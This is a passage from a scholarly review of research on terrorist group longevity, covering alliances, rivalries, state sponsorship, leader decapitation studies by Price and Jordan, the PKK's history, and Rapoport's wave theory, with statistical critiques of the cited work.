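| Period | Groups | Fall in hazard for each ally | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1985 | 203 | 33.8% | 11 to 51% |
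| 1985–2000 | 313 | 17.1% | 2 to 30% |
| 2000–2016 | 482 | 18.5% | 8 to 28% |

The intervals overlap so much that the higher figure for the first period may be due to chance. The effects in the last period seemed to vary over time, so Kahn left out 2000 and 2001, and the last figure fell to 16 percent.

Kahn also fitted ordinary survival models, in which each ally lengthened a group's life by about 30 percent. In the Weibull version, the shape parameter p is almost exactly 1, so a 30.5 percent longer life means a hazard about 23 percent lower (1 − 1/1.305). That reduction is within the range of the network estimates, which suggests that treating groups as independent caused little error in earlier research.

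These models can't show whether additional allies help less than the first, because they apply the same percentage reduction in risk to every ally. If a group with no allies has a 10 percent yearly risk of ending, a cut of 18.5 percent per ally lowers the risk to 8.2 percent with one ally, 6.6 percent with two and 3.6 percent with five. The fifth ally removes fewer percentage points than the first only because less risk remains. The percentage reduction must shrink eventually, because by this formula a group that kept 39 allies, the most in the data, would last nearly 30,000 years on average. The estimates mostly reflect the first ally or two, because groups had no more than two allies in about three-quarters of the years observed.

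Kahn's results support Phillips's finding that the number of allies matters more than their identity. A model that counted only a group's direct allies fitted the data much better, by the usual standards, than one that also counted the allies' allies or one that gave more weight to well-connected allies.

Allies could also shorten a group's life by making it more lethal, if deadlier attacks provoke the government. Kahn reports that groups were most likely to end at "intermediate" levels of lethality, although the result was not significant after 2000. The label is misleading, because Kahn's coefficients for the two earlier periods imply that the risk peaked at about one death a year, and nobody died in at least three-quarters of the years observed. The result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when an alliance helps a group kill fifty people instead of ten.

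### Whether strong groups attract allies

Allied groups may last longer because capable groups attract partners and would have survived anyway. Older groups have also had more time to find allies, which could explain the link, but there is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Phillips notes that many groups form alliances when they are young, and Kahn found no sign that a group's age affects how readily it forms or keeps alliances.

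The possibility that capability explains both alliances and survival is harder to rule out. Phillips (2019), in *Terrorist Group Rivalries and Alliances*, found that groups with allies tend to control territory, have religious aims and be of intermediate size. The study found little support for the idea that groups ally because they are weak. The largest groups last longest, so if strength fully explained both alliances and survival, they should probably have the most allies too. But mid-sized groups are still stronger than the tiny ones that make up many of the early failures, and controlling territory probably helps a group survive with or without allies. Kahn's models include neither group size nor territorial control. They include the number of people a group kills and whether it has bases in several countries, which are rough substitutes at best.

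The link between alliances and survival is especially strong in capable and authoritarian states, which is some evidence that allies help groups survive. A group that can't recruit openly or buy weapons at home has more to gain from a partner elsewhere. But a group in such a state may need to be unusually strong to last long enough to find a partner, and that would produce the same pattern even if allies didn't help.

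Gaps in the records could also make groups with allies appear to last longer. Suppose 100 groups last one year, 100 last twenty, and half of each set have an ally. Suppose also that researchers find 80 percent of the long-lived groups' allies but only 20 percent of the short-lived groups', because much less is known about short-lived groups. They would then record 40 long-lived and 10 short-lived groups as having allies. Long-lived groups would make up 80 percent of the groups with a recorded ally and only 40 percent of the others, even though having an ally had no effect on survival.

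Kahn's estimates, even if accurate, describe alliances that groups chose to form. A group like Shining Path may avoid alliances because it would be unusually easy to infiltrate through a partner. The estimates don't show that such a group would last longer with allies.

### When a partner disbands

What happens to a group after it loses an ally is a partial test of whether allies keep groups alive. If they do, the group should be more likely to end after the loss. If strong groups merely attract allies, the loss should make little difference, because the group is as strong as before. Kahn's estimates imply that losing one ally raises a group's hazard of ending by 19 to 51 percent, but only because the formula treats a loss as the exact reverse of a gain.

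Choi, Choi and Yang (2024), in *Longevity of Partnering Terrorist Organization*, studied cases in which a terrorist organization's partner disbanded, using attacks from 2001 to 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database. If both partners operated in democracies, the surviving organization became more likely to disband. Survivors were less likely to disband when the partners operated under different types of government than when they operated under the same type.

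The result for democracies fits the idea that groups depend on their allies, but there are at least two other explanations. Police who break up one group may find names and addresses that lead them to its partner. Or both groups may have faced the same crackdown or loss of public sympathy, and would have ended even if they had never been allies. In Kahn's network, groups were more than twice as likely to ally with a group in their own region as with one elsewhere, which makes the second explanation more plausible. Both explanations also fit the weaker effect between countries with different types of government, since those countries may be less likely to share intelligence or act at the same time.

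Choi and colleagues also found that groups were more likely to survive the end of a partner if that partner was religious. The reason isn't clear, but shared beliefs may play a part. Majalla's *The Death and Life of Terrorist Networks*, which draws on a data set of alliances between armed groups since 1950, argues that ideologically aligned allies can decide whether a group survives. When one partner ends, a group in a religious network may have other like-minded partners to turn to, or may take in that partner's remaining members.

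### Groups with violent rivals

Phillips (2015), in *Enemies with Benefits?*, studied global data on violence between terrorist groups from 1987 to 2005. Groups with violent rivals generally lasted longer, even though they were fighting another group as well as the state, and rivalry did not raise a group's chance of ending in any version of the analysis. But when Phillips separated the rivalries by type, only those between groups with substantially different goals were associated with longer survival. FARC and the right-wing Autodefensas in Colombia were rivals of this kind, as were the Irish Republican Army and the Ulster Defence Association. Rivals with similar goals, such as Fatah and Hamas, had no clear advantage.

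Phillips gives four reasons why a violent rival might help a group:

- Civilians who feel threatened may turn to the group for protection or sympathize with it. In Northern Ireland, people who had suffered political violence, or whose friends or relatives had, were more likely to support militant groups. Attacks on ETA in the 1980s increased sympathy for ETA.
- Fighting forces a group to learn new tactics, some of which it can copy from its rival.
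- Members gain another reason to stay, because they now have an enemy to defeat as well as their original cause.
- Violence can wreck peace talks that might have led a group to disarm. The Autodefensas repeatedly attacked in order to prevent concessions to FARC and the ELN, another left-wing guerrilla group.

Changes in public support may explain why the rival's goals matter. If a loyalist group kills Catholics in Belfast, frightened Catholics are unlikely to join the loyalists, so any gain in support goes to republican groups. When two republican groups fight, they compete for the same families, and one group's gain is largely the other's loss. The disruption of peace talks explains the difference less well, because groups with similar goals also disrupt them. For example, the Irish National Liberation Army stepped up its attacks whenever the more moderate Irish Republican Army was talking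 to the British government.

Long survival may also create violent rivals. Phillips's models allow for the possibility that only strong or durable groups have rivals, but it is difficult to account for this completely. A rebel army that fights for years has more time to provoke its opponents into arming themselves than a group that disappears after one bombing. In Spain, the Anti-Terrorist Liberation Group attacked ETA in the 1980s, when ETA had already been fighting for well over a decade. This reverse causation should mostly affect rivalries between groups with opposed goals, which are the only rivalries that Phillips links to longer survival. Phillips's 2019 study also found that groups with violent rivals are more likely to traffic drugs, have a state sponsor and operate in a country with a civil conflict. Any of these could help a group survive even if the rivalry did not.

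The evidence that rivalry rarely destroys terrorist groups is stronger than the evidence that it helps them. Phillips found perhaps one clear set of cases in which rivalry ended groups' terrorism. In Sri Lanka in the 1980s, the Tamil Tigers did so much damage to other Tamil groups that those groups gave up terrorism. Governments that tolerate or encourage fighting between terrorist groups, hoping they will destroy each other, will therefore probably be disappointed. Political Violence at Glance's *When Militant Groups Attack (Each Other)* applies this argument to al-Nusra Front and the Islamic State, and adds that their rivalry might even help them survive. But both were Sunni jihadist groups competing for many of the same recruits, so they look more like rivals with similar goals, and Phillips found no such benefit for rivals of that kind.

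### Why studies of competition disagree

Young and Dugan reached the opposite conclusion in *Survival of the Fittest*, finding that groups facing more competition ended sooner. They measured competition by the number of terrorist groups in the same country, whereas Phillips recorded direct violence between groups. A country with ten small left-wing groups that never attack one another therefore has a lot of competition by Young and Dugan's measure and none by Phillips's.

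Both findings could be correct. When many groups in one country share a limited supply of recruits, donors and publicity, each should be weaker. But a violent enemy can push supporters toward a group without taking any away. Phillips's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *How Terrorist Organizations Survive*, drew this distinction before either article appeared. It predicted that groups would not last as long in areas with more of them, and treated hostile ties between particular groups as a separate influence.

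The difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gaibulloev and Sandler's 2013 study also counted the groups in each country and found that competition either was associated with longer survival or had no significant link to it. The lists of groups probably matter too, because Young and Dugan's is far longer and a much larger share of its groups lasted a year or less.

A long list of groups that includes aliases can make competition appear to shorten groups' lives even when it doesn't. Suppose one organization carries out five bombings in a year and claims each under a different name. Researchers who take the names at face value will record five groups, each with four competitors, that all end within a year. A burst of real but short-lived protest groups would look much the same in the data. Measuring competition by violence between groups has the opposite problem.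 It can make competition appear to prolong survival, because groups usually have to last for a while and attract some attention before anyone records a fight between them.

The harmful effect of competition on group survival may come from counting aliases and one-attack groups as competitors. Young and Dugan could check this by counting only competitors that had been active for at least two years. If the effect disappeared, aliases and one-attack groups would be the likely cause.

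They also found that the group with the most attacks in its country, which they call the "top dog", was less likely to end than others. Competition may therefore shorten the average group's life while leaving the strongest group better off, as happened in Sri Lanka. But a group close to collapse presumably attacks less and loses its lead, so the top dog's advantage may partly reflect decline among the other groups.

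### Support and safe haven from states

A state can give a group far more than another terrorist group can, but it also has more to lose if someone retaliates. Carter's *A blessing or a curse?*, which analyzed endings by internal collapse and by force separately, found that these two facts have opposite effects on a group's survival. Resources from a sponsor helped groups hold together. But when the sponsor also gave a group safe haven, a place to live and operate on its territory, the group was more likely to be destroyed by the state it was attacking.

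A study that recorded only whether a group had a sponsor could miss both effects. The following yearly risks are invented to show how this could happen:

| Support | Internal collapse | Destruction by force | Total yearly risk | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% | 8% | 12.5 years |
| Money and weapons | 2% | 4% | 6% | about 17 years |
| Money, weapons and safe haven | 2% | 7% | 9% | about 11 years |

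If half of the sponsored groups had a safe haven, their average yearly risk would be 7.5 percent, barely below the 8 percent for groups without a sponsor.

A refuge may make a group easier to destroy because the host government learns where the leaders live, who visits them and how they communicate. If the target state threatens an invasion or sanctions, the host can protect itself by passing on this information or expelling the group. A sponsor that sends money from a distance usually knows less and faces less danger, so it has less information to give the target state and less reason to give it. A refuge also concentrates a group's members and camps where the target state's forces can attack them.

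According to *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, havens lengthen groups' lives, and they differ in whether the host government is willing and able to act against the group. This need not conflict with Carter's result, because the danger a group faces in a haven depends on the host. A capable government that chose to shelter a group can later hand it over, while a government that has lost control of a remote province can't easily hand over anyone there, even under heavy pressure. The target state can still attack the group directly, but with less help finding it.

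A group may be safest with support from a state that doesn't host it, or with bases in several countries so that no single host can betray the whole organization. Outside support can still end for reasons unrelated to the group, as it largely did for the FMLN when the Soviet Union collapsed.

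## Whether leader removal and repression shorten a group's life

Governments often try to end a terrorist group by killing or capturing its leader, which researchers call decapitation. In February 1999, Turkish agents in Kenya captured Abdullah Öcalan, who had helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in 1978 and had led its war against the Turkish state since 1984. The PKK lasted another 26 years, then announced its dissolution in May 2025 at Öcalan's request from prison. The political scientists Bryan Price and Jenna Jordan disagree about whether such long survival is typical. Price finds that losing a leader greatly raises a group's risk of ending, while Jordan finds no significant effect.

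### Price's study of 207 groups

Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, followed 207 groups in 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. He included groups that had carried out at least four attacks, one of them fatal, or that a major state had listed as terrorist. The data include 204 cases in which a group's top leader or co-leader was killed or captured, and 95 other changes of leader, such as resignations, expulsions and natural deaths. Price left out lower-ranking commanders. He measured a group's life from its first attack to its last, and counted a group as inactive after two years without violence.

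Price used a Cox model, a hazard regression that makes no assumption about how the underlying risk changes with age. A group counts as having lost a leader only from the date of the loss, so the PKK's years before its leader's capture count as years without a loss. Price tried three versions, which assumed that the effect lasted one year, two years or permanently. Depending on the version, groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end as groups that had not. Whether the state killed or captured the leader made no detectable difference.

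The raw counts look much less dramatic. Of the 131 groups that lost a leader, 93 (71 percent) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 of the other 76 (58 percent). These counts ignore how long each group lasted before and after the loss, which the model takes into account. (The article's text says that 131 groups ended and 76 survived, but its table gives 137 and 70. Price probably confused the endings with the numbers of groups that did and did not lose a leader.)

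Price argues that terrorist groups depend on their leaders because they are violent, secretive and held together by belief. Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down procedures or training a rival. Abimael Guzmán, the leader of Shining Path, prepared no successor. Drug cartels are also violent and secretive, but the money keeps attracting new leaders. The cocaine trade continued after Colombian and American forces killed Pablo Escobar in 1993.

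### How the effect shrinks with age

In a further model, Price let the effect of losing a leader change over time:

risk multiplier = exp(2.17 − 0.073 × t)

| t, in years | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 |

Price concludes that removing a leader may have no effect once a group is about twenty years old. The formula still gives a doubled risk of the group ending at that age, so presumably the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

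The article is unclear about what t measures. Most of the discussion treats it as the group's age, which supports Price's advice to remove leaders early. But a footnote describes it as the number of years since the group lost its leader, which would mean only that the effect of the loss fades over time. Age is more likely, because models of this kind usually measure time that way.

If t is age, Öcalan's capture in 1999, fifteen years into the PKK's armed campaign, roughly tripled the group's risk of ending. If that risk would otherwise have been 3 percent a year, the PKK would have had a 45 percent chance of lasting another 26 years with Öcalan free. After the capture, its chance would have been about 30 percent, assuming the effect faded to nothing by age 30. The PKK's survival is therefore only weak evidence against Price's finding.

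### Jordan's evidence that groups recover

Jordan's first data set covers 298 removals of leaders between 1945 and 2004. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al Qaida Survive Bin Ladin's Death*, Jordan reports that 53 percent of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70 percent of the groups that never lost one. Groups less than ten years old or with fewer than 100 members were the most vulnerable to removal. It rarely broke up groups with more than 500 members, and groups active for more than 40 years always survived it.

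Jordan attributes this to bureaucracy and local support. A group with administrative staff, rules and a chain of command can replace a leader more easily, and a sympathetic community keeps supplying money and recruits. Religious and separatist groups also don't need a particular leader to explain their beliefs, because a community already shares them. The PKK had most of these traits in 1999. It was a separatist movement with thousands of fighters and considerable support among Turkey's Kurds.

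However, the comparison between 53 and 70 percent has a serious flaw. The police have little time to find the leader of a group that collapses within months, so such a group usually counts as one that never lost its leader. If 50 of 100 groups collapse almost at once, and the police then remove the leaders of 25 of the remaining 50, the 75 groups that never lost a leader include all 50 early collapses.

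| Effect of removal | Collapse among the 25 that lost a leader | Collapse among the other 75 |
|---|---|---|
| None: 60 percent of the surviving groups collapse either way | 15 of 25 = 60% | 50 + 15 = 65 of 75 = 87% |
| Harmful: the rate rises from 60 to 80 percent | 20 of 25 = 80% | 65 of 75 = 87% |

Losing a leader appears to help groups survive in both rows, although it has no effect in the first and destroys groups in the second. Jordan's results show signs of this problem. Jordan considers secular groups, such as Marxist or fascist ones, the easiest to break up, yet even they fell apart about 7 percent less often if they had lost a leader. Price's model avoids the problem by counting the years before a group loses its leader separately from the years after.

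Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), which is harder to dismiss than the earlier work, analyzed 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 and again found that removing leaders had no significant effect on group survival. Price's 2019 book *Targeting Top Terrorists* maintains that losing a top leader significantly shortens a group's life.

### Why the two researchers disagree

Studies disagree partly because they count different people as leaders. Jordan includes the upper ranks as well as the top leader, and Jordan's book reports that removing the top leader is more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone below. Including deputies should therefore weaken the average effect. Large, durable groups also supply more cases because they have more commanders to lose. The book examines 198 attempts against leaders of the Islamic State alone, while a group of twenty people may supply only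 one case before it disappears.

How long researchers allow for a collapse also matters. Jordan's first study measured whether a group ended within two years of losing its leader. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups ended within that time, and another 53 ended later. Price argues that two years is too strict a test. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused its end. That is a good objection to the version of Price's model that treats the effect as permanent, but it doesn't explain the whole disagreement, because Price also found a higher risk of ending when the model limited the effect to one or two years.

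Jordan's and Price's data on size and religion conflict less than their conclusions do. Price reports that a group's size makes no difference after it loses a leader. But in Price's table, 36 of the 37 groups that had fewer than 100 members and lost a leader had ended, compared with 57 of the 94 larger ones (61 percent). Small groups often end whether or not they lose a leader, but this pattern is at least consistent with the one Jordan found.

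Price also writes that religious groups are almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, but this seems to misread the model. Among groups that had lost a leader, 17 of 36 religious ones had ended, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist ones. In the model, religious groups have a 77 percent lower risk of ending than nationalist groups before any loss. Losing a leader then appears to multiply the risk for religious groups by a factor about five times as large as for nationalist ones. Since 0.23 × 5 is about 1.15, religious groups that lose a leader end up with about the same risk as nationalist groups that do.

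Price and Jordan even disagree about individual cases. Price cites Shining Path as a group that scholars believe collapsed because of Guzmán's arrest in 1992. Jordan argues that it withstood the arrest because it still had a working organization and local support, and that it had already lost much of both by the time Peru captured Guzmán's successor in 1999.

### Separating the loss of a leader from other pressure

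Even a correct comparison of dates can't show that losing a leader causes a group to end. Police who find a leader have often infiltrated the group or arrested other members, and a group that can't protect its leader may already be failing.

Price tried to deal with this by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which have little to do with police pressure. Groups that lost leaders this way were 2.5 times as likely to end as others, although the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07). Price takes this as evidence that losing a leader itself makes a group more likely to end.

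However, none of the groups ended in the same year as a leader's natural death. The article gives the number of such deaths as 11 in one place and 16 in another. If groups normally have a 4 percent risk of ending each year, and a leader's natural death multiplied that risk by 6.7, about three of 11 such deaths should be followed by the group's end in the same year, and the chance of seeing none would be about 3 percent. Some of these leaders had long illnesses that gave their groups time to prepare, so the comparison with killings and captures isn't exact. Still, it suggests that part of the immediate effect of a killing or capture comes from the wider police or military operation.

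Comparing successful attacks on leaders with failed ones is a better test, because whether an attack succeeds depends partly on luck. *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012) made this comparison for campaigns against insurgents and found that the campaigns were more likely to end quickly when the government succeeded in removing the leader. Jordan objects that groups whose leaders survived an attack may have lost leaders on other occasions. That would make the two sets of cases more alike and tend to hide an effect, so it doesn't explain why Johnston found one. A stronger objection is that Johnston studied insurgencies, including some that did not target civilians, so the result may not apply to small terrorist cells.

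Removing leaders can also change how a group behaves. According to NDU Press (2023), Jordan's book finds that Islamist groups are 2.87 times as likely as others to resume attacks within a year of losing a leader. Wessel cites a 2023 study by Jadoon, Mines and Milton, which found that targeting lower-ranking leaders can weaken control over ordinary fighters and lead to more indiscriminate violence.

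### When repression prolongs a campaign

Repression affects more people than leader removal does, including many who don't belong to the group. Daxecker and Hess found that repression by democracies was associated with longer terrorist campaigns, while repression by authoritarian governments made little difference. They argue that harsh measures by a democracy are more likely to provoke a backlash among the group's potential supporters.

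Mass arrests can strengthen a group if the anger they cause brings in more recruits than the arrests remove. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, loses 200 a year to arrests and recruits 150, so it shrinks by 50 a year. If mass arrests raise its losses to 300 but anger at them raises recruitment to 350, it grows by 50 a year.

The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose work Wessel reviews, suggests that Israeli countermeasures contributed to Hamas's growing popularity from the 1990s onward. In 2004, Israel killed two of Hamas's top leaders, Ahmed Yassin and Abdel Aziz al-Rantisi, and Hamas won the Palestinian legislative elections two years later. But voters had other reasons to support the group, including its social services.

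Long campaigns could also lead to repression, because governments tend to use their harshest measures against groups that milder ones have failed to stop. In the 1990s, Turkey emptied thousands of Kurdish villages to deprive the PKK of food and shelter. This caused lasting resentment, but Turkey resorted to it only after the PKK had become a large guerrilla army. Turkey also held competitive elections while its military had great political power, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of the two types of government.

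### Early endings on the American far right

Most far-right groups in the United States disappear without a campaign of repression or the capture of a leader. Suttmoeller and colleagues cite a database that identified about 6,000 such groups active between 1990 and 2008. Only about 10 percent lasted more than three years. At least 80 percent were nonviolent, so this evidence concerns extremist organizations in general more than terrorist groups.

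In an earlier study of groups that lasted at least three years, the same researchers found that two internal conditions (size and factional splits) and two external ones (Internet use and the political environment) influenced whether a group survived. Research on other organizations gives internal causes more weight, attributing up to 80 percent of failures to them. The three-year minimum excluded about nine-tenths of far-right groups, so the four conditions may not explain why groups end within their first three years.

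Suttmoeller and colleagues apply the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's "liability of newness" to very young groups. Members of a new organization don't yet have stable relationships and are working out their roles. This would help explain why losing a leader is most dangerous in a group's first years. It also suggests that many young groups would have ended soon even if the police had not removed their leaders.

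### The PKK after Öcalan's capture

Öcalan kept much of his authority in prison. In 1999 he told the PKK to stop fighting and withdraw from Turkey, and it largely did so until 2004. If it had obeyed completely, it would count under Price's rule as having ended soon after it lost its leader, because more than two years would have passed without an attack. The rule doesn't distinguish between a group that collapses without its leader and one that stops attacking on its leader's orders.

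Price's article mentions the PKK, apparently under the name "Kurdistan People's Party", as a group whose demise scholars attribute to the arrest of its leader, Öcalan. But in 2012, when the article appeared, the PKK was in its heaviest fighting for more than a decade. It had changed its name twice and survived a split in 2004 that involved Öcalan's brother. Commanders based in the mountains of northern Iraq ran the war, which is the kind of continuity Jordan's theory predicts.

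In February 2025 Öcalan called on the PKK to disband. It declared a ceasefire in March, and in May it announced that a congress had voted to dissolve the organization and end the armed struggle. About thirty fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in Iraqi Kurdistan in July, and in October the PKK said it was withdrawing its remaining fighters from Turkey. At that point most of the fighters still had their weapons, and the PKK wanted Turkey to pass laws protecting members who returned.

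The PKK's history shows that a large separatist group can survive for decades after the capture of its leader, in this case Abdullah Öcalan. He remained influential, and the group stopped fighting in 1999 and voted to dissolve in 2025, both times at his request. But a peace process that he supported in 2013 collapsed two years later, so his influence had limits. Turkish drone strikes and political changes in Syria also contributed to the 2025 decision.

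When Turkey captured Öcalan in 1999 instead of killing him, it left alive someone with the authority to ask for an end to the war. Price found that killing and capturing leaders have similar effects on how soon groups end, but that finding doesn't account for the advantage of having a leader who can help negotiate the ending. Nobody can know how long the PKK would have lasted if Turkey had killed Öcalan or if he had remained free.

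## Generational waves of terrorism

Terrorist groups of the same kind often appear in many countries at about the same time and later become rare together. In the 1970s, when the PKK formed, left-wing groups were attacking governments across Europe, Latin America and the Middle East. Most of them disappeared long before the PKK dissolved. The best-known explanation for this pattern is David Rapoport's theory of waves. Rapoport divides modern terrorism into four waves of about forty years each and argues that a wave fades when the generation that started it grows old.

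### The four waves

Rapoport defined a wave as a period in which terrorism expands and then contracts in many countries, with most groups driven by a shared cause. Groups in all four waves wanted revolution but defined it differently.

| Wave | Period | Triggering events | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchist | 1880s–1920s | Reforms in Russia that raised hopes and then disappointed them | Assassinating rulers and officials, robbing banks |
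| Anti-colonial | 1920s–1960s | The Treaty of Versailles | Killing police officers, hit-and-run attacks on troops |
| New Left | 1960s–1990s | The Vietnam War | Hijacking aircraft, kidnapping, taking hostages |
| Religious | 1979 onward | The Iranian Revolution, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Suicide bombing, attacks meant to kill many people |

In *The Four Waves of Rebel Terror and September 11*, Rapoport argues that each wave began when political events exposed a weakness in governments and gave rebels hope. In Russia, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861 and later relaxed censorship, but the reforms fell short of what people had come to expect. Disappointed revolutionaries turned to assassination, and Narodnaya Volya ("The People's Will") killed the tsar in 1881. Railways, the telegraph and mass newspapers carried the idea abroad. Over the next twenty years, anarchists killed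 a French president, a Spanish prime minister, an Italian king and US President William McKinley.

The Treaty of Versailles broke up the defeated empires after the First World War in the name of self-determination, which made it harder for the victors to justify keeping their own. Groups such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the Irgun in Palestine and the National Liberation Front in Algeria mostly stopped assassinating famous politicians and killed police officers instead, because the police were the government's main source of information. The soldiers who replaced the police were clumsier and often committed atrocities, which won the rebels support.

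In the 1960s, the Vietcong's success against American forces persuaded young radicals that rich Western states were vulnerable. Groups such as the Red Brigades in Italy specialized in taking hostages. Rapoport counts more than a hundred hijackings in the 1970s, and 409 kidnappings from 1968 to 1982.

The religious wave began in 1979, when a revolution led by clerics overthrew the Shah of Iran and Muslim volunteers began to gather to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A new century in the Islamic calendar also began that year, and tradition led some believers to expect a redeemer. Islamic groups have been the most important in this wave, but Rapoport also includes Sikh, Jewish and Christian groups and Aum Shinrikyo.

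The waves' names are only rough labels. Rapoport acknowledged that most groups in the anarchist wave were nationalists or populists. The theory covers terrorism by rebels, not governments, and excludes groups with a single cause, such as the Animal Liberation Front. Right-wing groups have no wave of their own because Rapoport thought they mostly fought the groups that made up each wave.

### How a generation starts and ends a wave

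Millington (2024), in *Bad history*, a critique by a historian of modern Europe, sets out the generational mechanism that Rapoport developed over two decades of articles and a 2022 book:

1. An unexpected political event, such as a revolution or the defeat of a great power, becomes known around the world.
2. It makes the deepest impression on people who are then about 17 to 25, and they come to expect political change soon.
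3. The change doesn't come, and a few of them turn to terrorism. This happens in many countries because young people everywhere had heard about the same event.
4. The members grow older, and some give up or lose interest.
5. Their children don't find the cause inspiring, so few new groups form and the wave fades.
6. Another event impresses a new generation, and the next wave begins.

Governments can speed up a wave's decline by making concessions or catching terrorists. But the theory's forecasts depend on aging, because only aging gives the waves a regular length.

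Rapoport added the idea of generations to his wave theory late. In a 1999 encyclopedia entry, he described the four waves and gave the first three a length of 35 to 40 years, but he didn't mention generations. He also wrote that nobody could determine when the religious wave would end.

### Short-lived groups in a long wave

A wave of terrorism can last forty years, but Rapoport notes that the organizations in it normally disappear before it ends. He puts the average life of New Left groups at two years.

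Suppose that a wave inspires 20 new groups every year and that half of all active groups end each year, so that groups last two years on average. The number of active groups settles at 40, with 20 ending and 20 forming each year. Over forty years, the wave produces about 800 groups, hardly any of which last for more than a small part of it. When new groups stop forming, the number of active groups halves each year, and after five years only one or two are left.

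If only a quarter of the groups ended each year, 80 would be active at a time and the wave would take longer to die out, but its main phase would still last as long as new groups kept forming. The theory is therefore mostly about how many groups form and what kind, while the survival models in earlier sections are about what happens to them afterward. Knowing that a group belongs to the religious wave is little help in predicting how long it will last.

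A group founded late in a wave may find recruits scarce and end sooner than one founded early. Researchers could check this by comparing left-wing groups founded in 1970 with similar ones founded in 1985, but they would have to separate the effect of the wave from that of the Soviet collapse.

Some groups outlast their wave. Rapoport's example is the IRA, which began in the 1920s and was still active in 2002. When asked in 2022 why this happens, he said he wasn't sure he had an answer. One possible reason is that they adopt the next wave's methods. The Tamil Tigers, a secular group founded in the New Left period, took up suicide bombing after training in Hezbollah's camps.

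### A test on attack data

Rasler and Thompson (2009), in *Looking for Waves of Terrorism*, tested the theory on transnational attacks from 1968 to 2004 in the ITERATE database. They looked up all 1,483 groups named in it to classify them, but nearly half were too obscure to identify. The groups they classified account for about 44 percent of the attacks.

| Type of group | Attacks per year, 1968–1986 | Attacks per year, 1987–2004 | Deaths per year, 1968–1986 | Deaths per year, 1987–2004 |
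|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchist | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Nationalist | 65.2 | 32.0 | 113.4 | 98.4 |
| Left-wing | 40.8 | 33.8 | 44.4 | 30.6 |
| Religious | 14.9 | 23.8 | 36.6 | 144.1 |

(The deaths leave out September 11, because ITERATE lists those attackers as unknown.)

Rasler and Thompson derived eight predictions from the theory and report that seven held. Anarchist attacks were rare, nationalist attacks fell, and religious attacks rose. Left-wing attacks increased until the early 1990s and then dropped to about their 1960s level. Hostage-taking declined somewhat, deaths increased, and left-wing and religious groups concentrated more on American targets. The eighth prediction, that bombings would become more common, held only for religious groups.

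These trends fit the theory, but the ranking of groups by number of attacks fits it less well. Nationalists carried out the most attacks between 1968 and 1986, when the New Left should have been dominant. In the later period, which begins eight years into the religious wave, religious groups came third in attacks, although they killed the most people. Rasler and Thompson consider the nationalists' lead a minor problem, because nobody claims that a wave contains only one kind of group. That is a fair reply, but it makes the theory much weaker, because almost any mixture of rising and falling types would count as a wave if the dominant type didn't have to carry out the most attacks.

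They also acknowledge that 37 years of data are too few for a theory about 137 years. The data cover less than one forty-year wave.

The test also doesn't examine aging, so it shows that left-wing terrorism rose and fell but not that it fell because its members grew old. The speed of the fall suggests another cause. A generation ages gradually, so attacks should decline gradually too, but Rasler and Thompson describe the left-wing decline in the 1990s as "quite abrupt". The loss of Soviet support and of communism's appeal explains a sudden drop better.

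### Waves or strains

In *The Four Horsemen of Terrorism*, Parker and Sitter (2016) reject waves altogether. They argue that four kinds of terrorism have existed side by side since the middle of the nineteenth century, and they call these strains, as if terrorism were a virus. They trace each one to a "patient zero":

- **Nationalist:** Felice Orsini, who tried to kill Napoleon III with bombs in 1858 because he saw the French emperor as an obstacle to Italian unification.
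- **Socialist:** Karl Heinzen, a German radical whose 1853 pamphlet defended political murder.
- **Religious:** John Brown, the American abolitionist, whose followers killed five supporters of slavery in Kansas in 1856.
- **Exclusionist:** Nathan Bedford Forrest, the Confederate general who led the early Ku Klux Klan.

Parker and Sitter argue that terrorism spreads because groups copy one another, often across decades and between enemies. Eldridge Cleaver, a leader of the Black Panther Party in the 1960s, treated a Russian revolutionary's nineteenth-century manual as a bible. Yitzhak Shamir, a leader of the Jewish group Lehi, took the code name "Michael" in honor of the Irish rebel Michael Collins. French officers who opposed Algerian independence modeled their underground organization on the Algerian one they had been fighting. Parker and Sitter conclude that terrorism appears wherever people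 have the means, a motive and an opportunity, and that none of Rapoport's four types has ever gone away.

In *It Is Waves, Not Strains*, Rapoport (2016) replied that copying between groups is compatible with waves, and that Parker and Sitter deny the surges without offering evidence against them. He also argued that strains don't explain why terrorism changes. Parker and Sitter treat the New Left as an uninterrupted continuation of the anarchists, but Rapoport sees a gap of more than forty years between the two movements. Their methods also differed. New Left groups mainly took hostages, while anarchists assassinated rulers and refused to take hostages, partly because the killing of 56 hostages had damaged the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871.

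Much of this dispute arises because the two theories address different questions. Strains describe which kinds of terrorism exist, and waves describe how common each kind is at a given time, so they could both be real. Parker and Sitter write that the religious strain lay dormant for more than half a century after John Brown. A strain that nearly vanishes for decades and later spreads through many countries looks a lot like a wave.

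The evidence on nationalists favors strains over waves. According to Rapoport, the anti-colonial wave was over by the late 1960s, yet nationalists carried out more transnational attacks than any other type for most of the next two decades. Rapoport replies that later nationalists faced different conditions. Spain and Turkey didn't see themselves as colonial powers, and most members of the United Nations had become wary of separatists, so groups such as ETA and the PKK persisted without winning. This explains why later nationalists were less successful than those of the 1940s and 1950s, but not why there were still so many of them.

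### Problems with the generational clock

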